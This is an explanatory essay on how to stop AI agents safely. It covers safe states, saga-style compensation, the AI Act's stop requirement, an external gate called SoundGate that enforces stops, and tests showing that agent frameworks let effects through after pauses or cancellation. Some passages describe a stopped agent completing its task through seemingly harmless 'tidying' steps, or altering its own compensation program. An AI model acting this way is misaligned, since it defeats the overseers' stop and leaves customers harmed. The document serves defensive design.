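Some systems avoid the problem by cancelling one branch. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), an orchestrator, the component that distributes subtasks among agents operating computers, can kill a subtask that is repeating an error or has gone to the wrong website, mark it as cancelled, and let the tasks waiting for it proceed. The orchestrator is also instructed to remove the cancelled subtask from the inputs of later tasks, because otherwise a placeholder will end up in the final result. This design is sensible when the fault appears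 in a single branch. But when the clerk finds the wrong customer's name on the screen, the only work worth keeping is what the helper is doing for somebody else.

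## The case for stopping in a safe state

Ending the whole chain determines how much of the work stops, but not what state the work is left in. Suppose the clerk presses stop a second earlier than before, after the subscription system has confirmed the cancellation but before the harness has sent the refund request. If everything halts there, the customer loses the service and doesn't get the money back. That is worse for the customer than finishing step 2, which would have returned the £120, or never starting, which would have left the subscription in place.

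Many tasks pass through states like this one, which are harmless for a second but cause problems if they last. A stop command should therefore leave the work in a consistent state, even if the agent has to do a little more or undo something first. In the example, the customer should end up with either the subscription or the refund.

### Machines and chemical plants

An escalator can have two ways to stop. *The Law of Stop* explains that a "glide stop", used for ordinary halts, slows the steps gradually so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency stop acts at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure people. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. The last column of the table is an analogy and not part of the standard.

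| Stop category | On a machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | Kill the harness and revoke its credentials |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under control, then loses power | Bring the work to a consistent point, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest under control and keeps its power | Bring the work to a consistent point and keep the run ready to continue |

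A heavy spinning blade may coast for a long time after a category 0 stop, but a motor that still has power can brake it. Category 2 suits a robot arm that would drop its load if its motors lost power.

In a chemical plant, cutting the power could cause the accident that the stop was meant to prevent. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so an abrupt halt may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, following written procedures. Even when a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, US safety law bars it from excluding the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown.

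A plant also has an automatic safety system of sensors, control logic and shutdown valves. It moves the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement, such as vessel pressure, crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state, so a broken wire shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. If the automatic system fails, relief valves and physical containment still protect the plant.

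*The Law of Stop* makes the comparison with agents directly, pointing out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Designers can also copy the fail-safe principle. If the payment provider holds a refund for ten minutes and drops it unless the harness confirms, or if deleted data stays recoverable for a month, a harness that fails halfway does less damage. The most useful lesson may be that engineers define a plant's safe state before the plant starts, when they have time to work out what an abrupt halt would do.

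### The stop command that Java withdrew

Java's Thread.stop, the forced stop described in the first section, was the software equivalent of a category 0 stop. If it stopped a thread that had taken £120 from one balance but not yet added it to another, it released the thread's locks, and other threads could read the accounts with £120 missing. Those threads might then calculate interest or reject a payment using the wrong balances. According to OpenJDK, such damage could appear hours or even days later.

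Programmers couldn't reliably repair the damage either. Thread.stop raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts normal execution, and could do so at almost any point in the code. A programmer would have had to study every locked section and work out what to repair for each possible interruption. A second stop could interrupt the repair, so the repair code would have had to retry until it succeeded.

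OpenJDK recommends that the program set a shared variable instead. The thread checks the variable regularly and returns in an orderly way if it should stop, so it can finish both halves of the transfer before it checks. This is a cooperative stop, and OpenJDK concedes that no technique works in general for a waiting thread that doesn't respond to interruption. It adds that such a thread wouldn't have responded to Thread.stop either, so programmers lost less than it might seem when the command was removed.

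Java has been slow to remove its `Thread.stop` command. In *Remove Thread.stop*, the change request to delete it from version 26, Bateman notes that Java had strongly discouraged its use for more than 25 years. From version 20 the command only raised an error, and the request has now been approved.

The lesson from threads applies only partly to agents. Threads share memory, so one thread's half-finished change can leave the others working with bad data. When the operating system kills a whole harness, the harness's memory disappears, damaged or not. The changes the agent has made elsewhere remain, and no lock ever covered the subscription and the refund together.

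### Running a chain backwards

A transaction solves this problem within a single database. It groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, and if something interrupts the work, the database discards the unfinished changes. The account closure can't be one transaction, because the subscription system, the payment provider and the mail server keep separate records. Even in one database, a long transaction may lock data that other programs need.

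In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to break up long transactions, which they called a saga. A saga is a chain of small transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. For each transaction Tᵢ, the programmer also writes a compensation Cᵢ that offsets it. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole chain runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the chain completes some number of steps j, fails, and runs the compensations backwards:

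T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A saga undoes its steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it creates a customer record and then an invoice that refers to that record, it has to delete the invoice first.

A compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Each small transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other programs can see the change and act on it before the compensation runs, and a customer may already have read the invoice. A saga can also recover forwards, by retrying the failed step from a saved point and completing the chain. Garcia-Molina and Salem were concerned with failures, but a stop command presents the same choice between undoing the finished steps and completing the remaining ones.

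An agent's model picks its steps as it goes, so no programmer knows the chain in advance. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co therefore proposes attaching compensations to tools. A model that can call any of fifty tools has no general way to determine how to undo each one, so whoever connects a tool to the agent should write its compensation at the same time and classify the tool as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A reversible tool has a clean inverse, such as voiding a pending charge. A compensable tool has no inverse, but another action can make up for its effect, such as refunding a completed charge or sending a correction after an email. The system cannot undo the effect of an irreversible tool, such as one that runs a destructive command on files without saved versions, so the post recommends that a person approve each use.

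This advice comes from practice and has no measurements to support it. Its classes are also a little too simple, because a charge from a single payment tool can be reversed while it is pending but only compensated for once it has settled. A harness therefore has to check how far each effect has progressed as well as which tool produced it.

Stopping in a safe state also requires a reliable list of effects. The model's own account is unreliable because it can be lost in a crash, and it may list a call as successful when the other system recorded something different. tianpan.co recommends a ledger, a database table in which the harness records each call before making it, then adds the response and the status of any compensation. After a stop, the software can work through the ledger from the last entry to the first.

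### Undoing or finishing the account closure

The effects in the account closure can be classified in the same way:

| Effect | Class | What could undo or offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the subscription | Reversible if the system can restore the old terms, otherwise compensable | Reinstate the subscription, or open a new one |
| Refund of £120 | Reversible if the provider can still withdraw it, compensable once paid | Withdraw it, or ask the customer to repay it |
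| Data export | Reversible until someone downloads the file | Delete the file |
| Email to the customer | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Deletion of the stored data | Irreversible unless a backup exists | Nothing, or restore the backup |

Reading the account changed nothing, so it needs no compensation. In the original case, the clerk pressed stop after the harness had sent the refund request but before it received an answer. Whether the software should go back or forward depends on why the clerk pressed stop.

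If the agent was closing the wrong customer's account, the work should go back:

1. The harness ends the export and deletes the partial file.
2. It asks the payment provider what happened to the refund. This is only a query, so it can't make matters worse.
3. If the provider has not paid, the harness withdraws the request. If the provider has paid, a person at the company asks the customer for the £120, because taking it from the customer's card without permission would be a new wrong. If the provider doesn't answer, nobody asks for the money yet, because the customer may never have received it.
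4. The harness reinstates the subscription. It doesn't have to wait for the provider, since the customer should have the subscription whatever happened to the refund.

A strict saga would reverse every completed step automatically. This is dangerous when a step's outcome is unknown, as with the third step, because compensating for an effect that never happened creates a second error.

Now suppose the agent had the right customer, who did ask to leave, and the clerk stopped it because the refund seemed too high. Reinstating the subscription would be a mistake, because the company might start billing someone who had cancelled. It is safer to have someone settle the right amount, let the export finish, and send the customer an accurate email. The deletion can wait, because keeping the data for another day does no harm and may help to correct the refund.

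The timing of the stop can also change which response is safest. If it arrives when step 4 has deleted half the data of a customer who asked to leave, finishing the deletion is safer, because the remaining half is of little use for repairs and the customer wanted it gone. If the agent is deleting the wrong customer's data, the safest stop is an immediate one, even in the middle of a record, because it leaves fewer records to reconstruct.

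The software therefore can't determine from the ledger alone which state is safe. It can still bring the work to a holding state that makes sense in either case, where it sends nothing to the customer, deletes no stored data, keeps the partial export private, and finds out what happened to the refund. The wrong customer will be without a subscription until somebody decides what to do next, but a few minutes of that usually matter less than a wrong guess about the reason for the stop.

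### The phrase in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build in this ability, and the deployer, the organisation using the system, must ensure that someone oversees it. *The Law of Stop* notes that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state, and finds other countries' laws on stopping AI limited as well.

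The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The high-risk categories include agents that sift job applications, but probably not agents that close accounts for an ordinary subscription business. A company that builds a job application agent for its own use can take on the provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), and would then have to supply the stop procedure too.

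Harmonised standards could explain what that procedure must do. These are technical standards that the EU lists in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In May 2026, Data Protection Report named only three drafts open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management.

A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed in August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, lists in its contents a clause headed "Safe state transition", separate from the clauses on overriding and reversing. The clause is at most about a page long. DIN gave the public until 7 October 2026 to comment, so the wording may change. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector".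 A clause that short and general is unlikely to settle what to do with a half-closed account. At most, it could require each provider to define a safe state for its own system.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that if several connected agents coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, they count as one system for classification, so a provider can't escape the duty by splitting the task among helper agents. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming Commission guidelines, including some on risk management and quality management. Those might touch on safe states, but they aren't about the stop procedure. For now, designers have to decide for themselves what "safe state" means.

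### No general definition

They can't simply borrow the engineers' definition, because engineers can describe a plant's safe state in temperatures and pressures, and office work has no such measurements. As the two customers show, identical records can also be safe in one case and harmful in another.

Stopping safely is somewhat easier in programming because version control stores earlier versions of the code, which the harness can restore. If an agent stops halfway through renaming a function in forty files, the program probably won't run. The harness can get a working program by restoring the last version that passed its tests or by letting a renaming tool that follows fixed rules finish the job. But restoring the files doesn't undo changes elsewhere, so if the agent has also started to change the structure of a live database, the restored code may no longer match it.

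Even without a general definition of a safe state, a company can write down, for each kind of task it gives an agent, the points where the agent can safely stop and how to return to one from each point in between. This takes effort, and people will miss cases. It works best for routine tasks such as closing accounts. For an open-ended request, where nobody can predict which tools the model will use, the designer may have to rely on how the individual tools are classified.

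Putting the steps in a better order can reduce the number of points where stopping is unsafe. The account closure already puts the irreversible deletion last. If the agent also waited for a confirmed refund before cancelling the subscription, a stop between the two would leave the customer with both the money and the service. That costs the company something, but it is easier to fix than leaving the customer with neither.

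### Who should do the tidying up

Compensation means the software keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A clerk who presses the button and then sees new entries in the subscription system may reasonably conclude that the stop failed. Compensation also appears to break Joshi and Khan's rules for a halt, under which no tool starts, or no further effect of the run occurs, once the stop is in force.

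Both rules can hold if the compensation is a separate run. The old run stays stopped permanently, and the new one has its own identity, ledger entries and stop command. The clerk's screen should show the old run as "stopped" and the new one as "restoring the subscription". tianpan.co points out that compensations can fail too, so the software must be able to resume from the point of failure, and recommends testing what happens when another stop arrives during the compensation. Java programmers had the same problem when a second stop interrupted a repair.

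Letting the stopped agent do the tidying up is worse, because the model then has to judge which actions a safe state requires. It might reason that the customer should hear about the cancellation, and send the email. It might then decide that a closed account's stored data should be deleted, and delete it. The agent would have completed the task that the clerk stopped, through steps that each looked like tidying up, even if it had no intention of resisting. *The Law of Stop* describes this kind of drift, in which an agent takes one small, seemingly sensible step after another until it crosses a line, as the common failure in realistic settings. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, a period for tidying up gives the attacker more time.

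For this reason, the stopped agent should take no part in the compensation. The harness cuts the model off at once, just as it does when it stops the whole chain. A fixed program that people have written and tested beforehand then reads the ledger and brings the work to the holding state. It can take only prepared actions, such as deleting a partial file or querying a payment. The stop command doesn't include the clerk's reason for stopping, so the program shouldn't choose between undoing and finishing. It can show the clerk what has happened and offer two prepared routines, one to restore the account and one to complete the closure. The clerk may also want a mixture, like the user in tianpan.co's example who cancels a calendar invitation but lets an email stand.

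The program also needs a time limit, perhaps two minutes for the account closure. Without one, a payment provider that never responds could keep the program running indefinitely. When the time is up, the program ends and gives the clerk a list of what it has settled, what is still in doubt and what needs a person. The limit should cover only the automatic work, since getting £120 back from a customer may take weeks. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the harness should revoke the agent's credentials before the program reaches the holding state, even if this leaves some records inconsistent.

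The person who notices a problem isn't always the right one to choose the routine. *The Law of Stop* recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An office could go further and let anyone who sees the agent at work press the stop button, because a holding state does little harm. Somebody who knows what the customer asked for could then decide whether to restore the account or finish closing it.

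A fixed program's trustworthiness depends on the controls over who can change it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit files and run commands might similarly alter its compensation program, either under an attacker's direction or while trying to fix an unrelated error. The program should therefore run under its own credentials, on a system the agent can't write to, and use a ledger whose past entries the agent can't change.

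## The case for enforcing the stop where actions take effect

A program that restores the customer's account works only if the old run has ended. Otherwise, it might reinstate the subscription, and a minute later a thread that survived the shutdown could send the cancellation again. This could happen even if the harness had signalled every process on its list and killed the ones that didn't respond, because the surviving thread was never recorded there.

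Stopping a chain by ending its processes requires a complete list of them, and the model's future steps are even harder to list because the model hasn't written them yet. There are far fewer places where the work can change anything outside the agent, and the company chose them. The account-closing agent can pay a refund only through the payment provider and write to the customer only through the mail server. Software at those points only has to recognise that a request belongs to a stopped run and refuse it, without finding the process behind it.

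There is a theoretical reason to expect that a stop can be enforced where actions take effect. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied software that watches a program's steps and ends the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor cannot see future steps, so it can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected from the steps so far. One of the paper's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a file has been read and, once one has, block every message. "No effects after a stop" is the same kind of rule. Basin et al. (2012), who refined this theory, summarise the condition as requiring that the sequence of actions alone is enough to determine whether the program complies. A stop rule meets this condition provided that the sequence includes the moment when someone pressed the button.

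### Four clauses

Khan states what people expect of a stop in four clauses. "Gated" effects are those the company wants a stop or an approval to control.

1. **Approval:** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the decision.
2. **Rejection:** a rejected effect never happens.
3. **Resumption:** each effect happens at most once, even if the software repeats a step when it resumes.
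4. **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of the run happens.

The caller is the person or program that issued the command. All four clauses treat an effect as happening at its commit point, so a tool may prepare a refund during a pause as long as it doesn't send it. A tester can therefore check each clause with a yes-or-no question about the records, such as whether an email was sent after the stop. None of the six agent frameworks that Khan tested met the whole contract.

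### Why something has to hold the calls back

The approval clause is hard to enforce when a model issues several calls at once. In step 2 of the account closure, the company may want nothing to happen until the clerk has approved the refund. The framework pauses the refund, but the other call ends the subscription while the clerk is still reviewing it. If the clerk then rejects the refund, the customer has lost the subscription without getting the money back.

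Khan argues that designers have only three options here, given two assumptions:

- Calls in the same step can run at the same time, and each can take effect independently.
- An approval request suspends only its own call, and nobody can answer it until the step has handed control back to a program that can deliver the answer.

The subscription call can reach its commit point before the clerk answers, because the answer can't arrive until the step hands back control. The proof then has three cases. If nothing makes the call wait, the subscription ends during the pause. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, that schedule also holds back every other call with an effect, so the framework no longer runs those calls in parallel. Otherwise, a component outside the schedule holds the call and releases it after a decision. This component is an admission point, and a gate is one way to build it.

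Much of this is classification, and Khan doesn't claim it as a general impossibility theorem. Its main use is to rule out some tempting fixes. For example, a faster clerk wouldn't help, because the subscription ends before anyone can answer.

Running the calls one after another is reasonable for many office tasks. In the account closure, it would add a few seconds, and it is safer anyway to cancel the subscription only after the refund is confirmed. But running calls in order protects only the approval. It doesn't stop a thread that continues after the run is cancelled, because that thread no longer belongs to any step.

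The argument also allows for an admission point inside a framework. Khan prefers a separate program because the failure is in the frameworks' own scheduling, and because a company that uses several frameworks would otherwise need a fix in each, which any upgrade might break. In the frameworks that *Airlock* compares, any checks before an effect run inside the agent's own process, not where the action takes place. One of them, CrewAI, lets a call go ahead after some kinds of error in the check.

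### How the gate decides

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent. The company wraps each tool that has effects. The wrapper submits the effect to the gate and carries it out only if the gate returns "release".

A submission names the run and gives a key that identifies the effect within that run. It also states whether the effect needs approval. The run and the key together are the effect's identity. The gate keeps a record of cancelled runs, released effects, rejected effects and effects that are waiting for a decision. It takes each submission through the following checks and acts on the first that applies:

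1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this identity, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this identity, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, record the identity as released and answer "release".

The checks for cancelled runs, duplicates and rejections all end in a refusal, so their order mostly affects which reason the gate reports. It matters more that they come before the approval check, because otherwise the gate could send a cancelled or completed action to a supervisor again. The run check also has to come first because, once a run is over, the gate can delete its individual records to save memory and keep only a mark that the run is closed.

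To cancel a run, the gate marks it as cancelled and drops any effects it is holding for that run. It doesn't search for processes, so cancelling works the same way for two threads or two hundred. When a decision arrives, the gate checks the mark again before releasing anything. This prevents a fault in Joshi's list of corner cases, in which someone clicks "allow" on a request still on the screen after a stop, and the harness runs the step.

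The gate doesn't record that a run is paused, and it holds only the calls the wrapper has marked as needing approval. To keep the subscription active while the clerk considers the refund, the company must mark both calls, and the clerk must decide on both. Calls that only read data don't go through the gate, so other work can continue in the meantime.

### The account closure at the gate

In this version of the example, issuing the refund and cancelling the subscription need no approval, but exporting the customer's payment details does. The run is called closure-17.

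| Time | What reaches the gate | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Cancel the subscription | Releases it |
| 10:00:00 | Refund £120 | Releases it, and the tool sends the request to the provider |
| 10:00:02 | Export the payment details | Holds it for the supervisor |
| 10:00:05 | The clerk's stop | Marks closure-17 as cancelled and drops the held export |
| 10:00:06 | The supervisor's "allow" | Refuses, because the run is cancelled |
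| 10:01:00 | Refund £120 again, from a surviving thread | Refuses, because the run is cancelled |
| Midnight | Close the customer's login, from a forgotten timer | Refuses, because the run is cancelled |

The call at 10:01 comes from the refund's automatic retry, which the harness should have ended but didn't. If nobody had pressed stop, the gate would still have refused this call, but as a duplicate. If the thread keeps running and tries something else, the gate will refuse that too.

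The program that restores the account has its own run identity, so the gate lets it reinstate the subscription while closure-17 stays blocked. Because the gate blocks by run identity, every helper and timer has to submit its effects under the identity of the run it serves. If the export helper registered as a new run, the clerk's stop would not block it.

### Naming an effect

The key in a submission is an idempotency key, which, like Tallam's idempotency token, marks repeats of the same action. Khan describes three ways to choose one. A programmer can name the effect in the code, for example "refund" plus the order number. Software can compute the key from the details of the call, such as the customer and the amount. The key can also be the identifier that some frameworks issue for each call, but this works only if the framework reuses the identifier when it repeats the step.

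The choice matters when the clerk corrects the refund from £120 to £90. If the key is based on the order, the gate blocks the second refund as a duplicate, and somebody has to deal with the extra £30 by hand. If the key is based on the amount, the gate treats the £90 refund as a new effect and releases it, so the customer may be paid twice. Khan recommends treating changed details as a new effect, which makes sense when a framework repeats a step exactly. But a model that writes the call again may change the details even when the action is the same. For example, a reworded email would get a new key, and the customer would receive both versions.

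Badly chosen keys can't make the gate release the same identity twice. If two different effects share a key, the gate blocks the second, and somebody will probably notice. But if each attempt gets a new key, the gate can't detect repeats, and the company has only whatever protection the framework offers.

An "at most once" guarantee also allows for an effect that never happens. The gate records that it has released an effect, but not whether the effect happened. If the refund tool crashes before sending the request, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate. A tool can avoid some of these losses by repeating its request to the provider within a single release, with a key that lets the provider recognise the repeats.

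### Small, separate and always in the way

The gate derives from the reference monitor, an idea from early computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. It proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that size alone ruled out GCOS III, a commercial operating system that had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software.

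A stop command inside an agent framework has similar weaknesses, because it is part of a large program and shares a process with the work it is meant to control. SoundGate resists tampering better because it runs as its own process and requires each approval or rejection to carry a code that only the holder of a secret can compute. An attacker on the network therefore can't forge a decision. However, the gate relies on the wrapper to identify the run correctly and to report whether an effect needs approval, and Khan doesn't try to protect against a wrapper that an attacker controls.

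Khan's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that nothing can bypass the gate. The wrapper takes about 20 lines of Python, but the company also has to find every tool that has an effect. If it misses one that issues refunds, those refunds will still go out during a pause or after a stop, without warning.

Khan therefore also uses Linux features to block a tool's process from every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. The refund tool can no longer reach the payment provider directly either, so the gate, or a program beside it, has to forward the requests that the gate releases. Further restrictions cover files and memory that the tool could share with other programs.

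Some paths are still hard to close. A model sometimes invents the name of a tool, and if the harness has a general routine for unknown names, that routine needs a wrapper too. The company can't put a wrapper around tools that run on a model provider's servers. With a general tool such as a web browser, a click that issues a refund may look much like a click that opens a page, so the wrapper needs a way to tell them apart.

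### What Khan verified

The gate's core is small enough for formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical description of a program. Khan verified a model of the core and then tested whether the actual code behaves like the model. One proof covers submissions, decisions and cancellations that arrive one at a time. For a few runs and keys, a second tool checked every order in which they could arrive, covering almost 75 million states in the largest case. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

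Khan ran the model and the code on the same random sequences, about 12 million operations in all, and they never differed. With 95% confidence, this puts the chance of a difference below about one in four million for each operation of the kind tested. This is good evidence, but Khan acknowledges that it doesn't prove the code correct. The compiler, the operating system and the disk also have to work properly.

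The work found real mistakes. In an early version, software could submit a held effect a second time and mark it as not needing approval. The gate would release it, then release it again when someone approved the original. Khan also planted five faults in the code, and the tests caught them all. One fault weakened the check for a cancelled run when a decision arrives. It did damage only if the decision and the cancellation came at almost the same moment, as the supervisor's click and the clerk's stop easily could. Since Khan wrote the gate, its model and its tests, a check by somebody else would be more useful than testing another million operations.

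### A delay between permission and action

Even if every effect goes through the gate, some time passes between the release and the effect. The gate might release the refund just before the computer freezes the tool for ten seconds. During those seconds the clerk presses stop and the gate marks the run as cancelled. The tool then resumes and sends the refund, which the gate has already permitted. This doesn't break the gate's rule, because the gate released nothing after the cancellation. But the refund still goes out after the clerk saw the stop, which the cancellation clause forbids. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't call back an effect that is already on its way.

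Kleppmann (2016) analysed the same problem in locks, which programs use so that only one of them changes a file at a time. If a program freezes until its lock expires, a second program can take the lock and change the file. The first program can then resume and overwrite that change. Checking the lock again just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after it is sent. In an incident at GitHub, it delayed data by about 90 seconds.

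Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a program takes the lock. The first program gets 33 and the second gets 34, and each sends its number with every write. Once the storage system has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. The data platform Hazelcast offers locks that issue such tokens.

A company could use the same idea for a stop. Each request to the subscription system would carry a number for its run, and the stop would raise the lowest number that the system accepts for that customer. In Kleppmann's example, the second program's write gives the storage system the new number, but there may be no further write after a stop, so the harness would have to send the new minimum as part of the stop.

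This works only if the receiving system checks the number. The company can add that check to its own subscription system but not to an outside payment provider. For calls to the provider, it can instead delay confirming the stop. The clerk's screen could show "stopping" until every released call has returned a result, and then "stopped". That would satisfy the clause, which applies from the moment the caller sees the stop. A crashed tool will never return a result, though, so after a time limit the screen has to show that the outcome of one refund is unknown.

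### Requests that get no answer

In the original example, the provider may have paid the refund, or it may not have received the request, which could still be on its way. Reaching a time limit doesn't reveal which happened. As Kleppmann points out, a request that times out doesn't show that the other computer is down, because the network may be slow or the local clock may be wrong.

The company can ask the provider whether it made the refund, but "no refund found" isn't final while the request could still arrive. If the company wants the customer to have the £120, and the provider recognises idempotency keys, the company can safely repeat the request with the same key. It has to do so from a new run, because the gate blocks the old one. If the company doesn't want to pay, it needs the provider to cancel the key so that the original request is refused whenever it arrives. If the provider can't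 do that, somebody has to check again later, and until then the company should record the refund as "unknown" in the ledger.

If the provider has already paid, the gate can't undo the payment, and the company can only compensate for it. The same problem arises when one action has two stages. In many card payments, the seller first reserves the money and later collects it, and each stage needs its own key and release. A stop between the two prevents the collection, but the reservation remains until someone removes it. Khan suggests asking for approval at the stage that can't be revoked.

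### Refused and waiting work

A gate that refused every action would satisfy all four clauses. Schneider shows that the same holds for any rule a monitor can enforce, because forbidding more actions never violates such a rule. The clauses are therefore a poor measure of a gate unless the company also measures how much legitimate work gets through.

If a wrapper can't reach the gate, it has to refuse the effect, because otherwise an attacker or a simple network fault could switch off the protection. An outage would therefore halt every agent that uses the gate, including those doing legitimate work such as closing the right accounts. If the gate's log is damaged anywhere except in an unfinished last entry, SoundGate won't start until an operator repairs it. Refusing to act is usually the better way to fail for refunds and emails, since most of them can wait an hour. It is much less suitable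 for an agent that keeps a service running, because refusing an action there may itself do harm.

An effect can also wait forever, because the clauses restrict what can happen before a decision but don't require anyone to make one. Schneider's theory explains why a monitor can't enforce a rule that the supervisor must "eventually" decide. However long the supervisor has taken, the answer might still come, so the rule is never clearly broken. A monitor can, however, enforce a maximum waiting time. Khan adds a separate program that rejects a held effect once its time is up, and the rejection stands even if the supervisor clicks "allow" a second later. The export then has to start again as a new effect.

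While an effect waits for a decision, the rest of the agent keeps reading and planning, and it may rely on information that the decision will make out of date. After a stop, a surviving helper can also keep reading customer records and running up model charges. Blocking effects doesn't end the helper, so the harness still has to find and end it. That search is less urgent if every route to the mail server and the payment provider goes through the gate, because the helper can't email the customer or move money in the meantime.

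## Whether the stop commands of current agent software hold

A company needs a separate gate only if the stop commands in its agent software let effects through. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* tests the stop commands of six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tested releases were current in mid-2026 and included LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph.js 1.4.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1.

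Khan wrote small test programs in which a script, instead of a language model, issues a fixed set of actions. Each action adds a line to a log where a real tool would pay a refund or send an email. The program then pauses, cancels or times out the run, and the framework fails if the log shows an action that the stop should have prevented. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. Khan also listed in advance the outcomes that would reduce the work to a case study of two frameworks: the other frameworks passing every test, and developers fixing the observed faults before the paper was submitted.

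### How effects get through

All five frameworks that can request approval before an action paused only the branch that requested it. Actions on parallel branches still took effect. For example, a subscription could end before a clerk can approve or reject a refund. Khan left CrewAI out of the count because it requests human feedback only after a tool has run.

The refund did wait, though, so the command worked for anyone who wanted to approve that one payment. Only someone who thought the whole run was paused was misled. Khan argues that the commands' names and documentation suggest that the whole run pauses, and found only one framework whose documentation states the difference between pausing one action and pausing the run.

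In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, the user gui asked how a safety check in LangGraph could immediately stop an agent running in parallel. According to the reply, LangGraph cancels the other branches when one of them raises an ordinary error. An approval request raises a special signal that the scheduler deliberately excludes from this rule, so the other branches continue. A programmer can raise an error instead, but that ends the run and doesn't undo what the other branches have already done.

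Resuming after an approval can also repeat an effect. A LangGraph workflow consists of nodes, each a piece of code. If a node pays the refund and then asks the clerk whether to send the email, LangGraph restarts the node from its first line when the clerk answers. The node pays the refund again, and the customer gets £240. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks passed because they resume from data that includes the results of finished work. LlamaIndex passed because it restores a record of finished steps.

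LlamaIndex's passing result doesn't cover a step that is itself waiting for a person. The framework replays that step when the answer arrives, so a refund issued before the wait could go out twice in LlamaIndex too. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up from August, quotes LlamaIndex's instruction to programmers writing such steps: "make any preceding work safe to re-execute".

In Python, cancellation can stop an asynchronous tool, which yields to other code at certain points, but it can't stop a blocking tool. A blocking tool usually runs on a separate thread, and cancelling the run ends only the code waiting for that thread. The caller sees a cancelled run, but the thread still sends the refund. All five Python frameworks failed to stop a blocking tool. In LangGraph.js, even an asynchronous tool finished its effect, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, the object it uses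 to represent pending work. The clerk who presses stop can't tell which kind of tool is running.

A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock, and it can fail in the same way.

| Framework | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Repeated effect on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Failed | Failed: restarts the node | Failed with a blocking tool, passed with an asynchronous one | Failed, with a deadline set in the surrounding program |
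| LangGraph.js | Failed | Failed: restarts the node | Failed even with an asynchronous tool | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Passed: restores finished steps | Failed with a blocking tool | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Passed: keeps finished results | Failed with a blocking tool, passed with an asynchronous one | Failed, with a deadline set in the surrounding program |
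| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Passed: keeps finished results | Failed with a blocking tool, passed with an asynchronous one | Passed with an asynchronous tool, refuses a time limit on a blocking one |
| CrewAI | No approval before an action | Not tested | Failed with a blocking tool | Reports the timeout only after the effect has landed |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so their timeout failures show what happens when a programmer adds one in the usual way. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline and the effect happens anyway, though it doesn't give a false report. OpenAI's refusal is the most sensible response in the last column, because the programmer gets an error while setting up the tool, before anyone relies on a limit the software can't enforce.

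### The reach of a pause in LangGraph

Khan designed the approval tests to expose the fault, so they can't show how much of a workflow it affects. To find out, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval request in a random place, one to three nodes that had effects, and nodes that only read data. LangGraph runs such a tree in rounds, starting every node that is ready and waiting for all of them to finish before it starts the next round.

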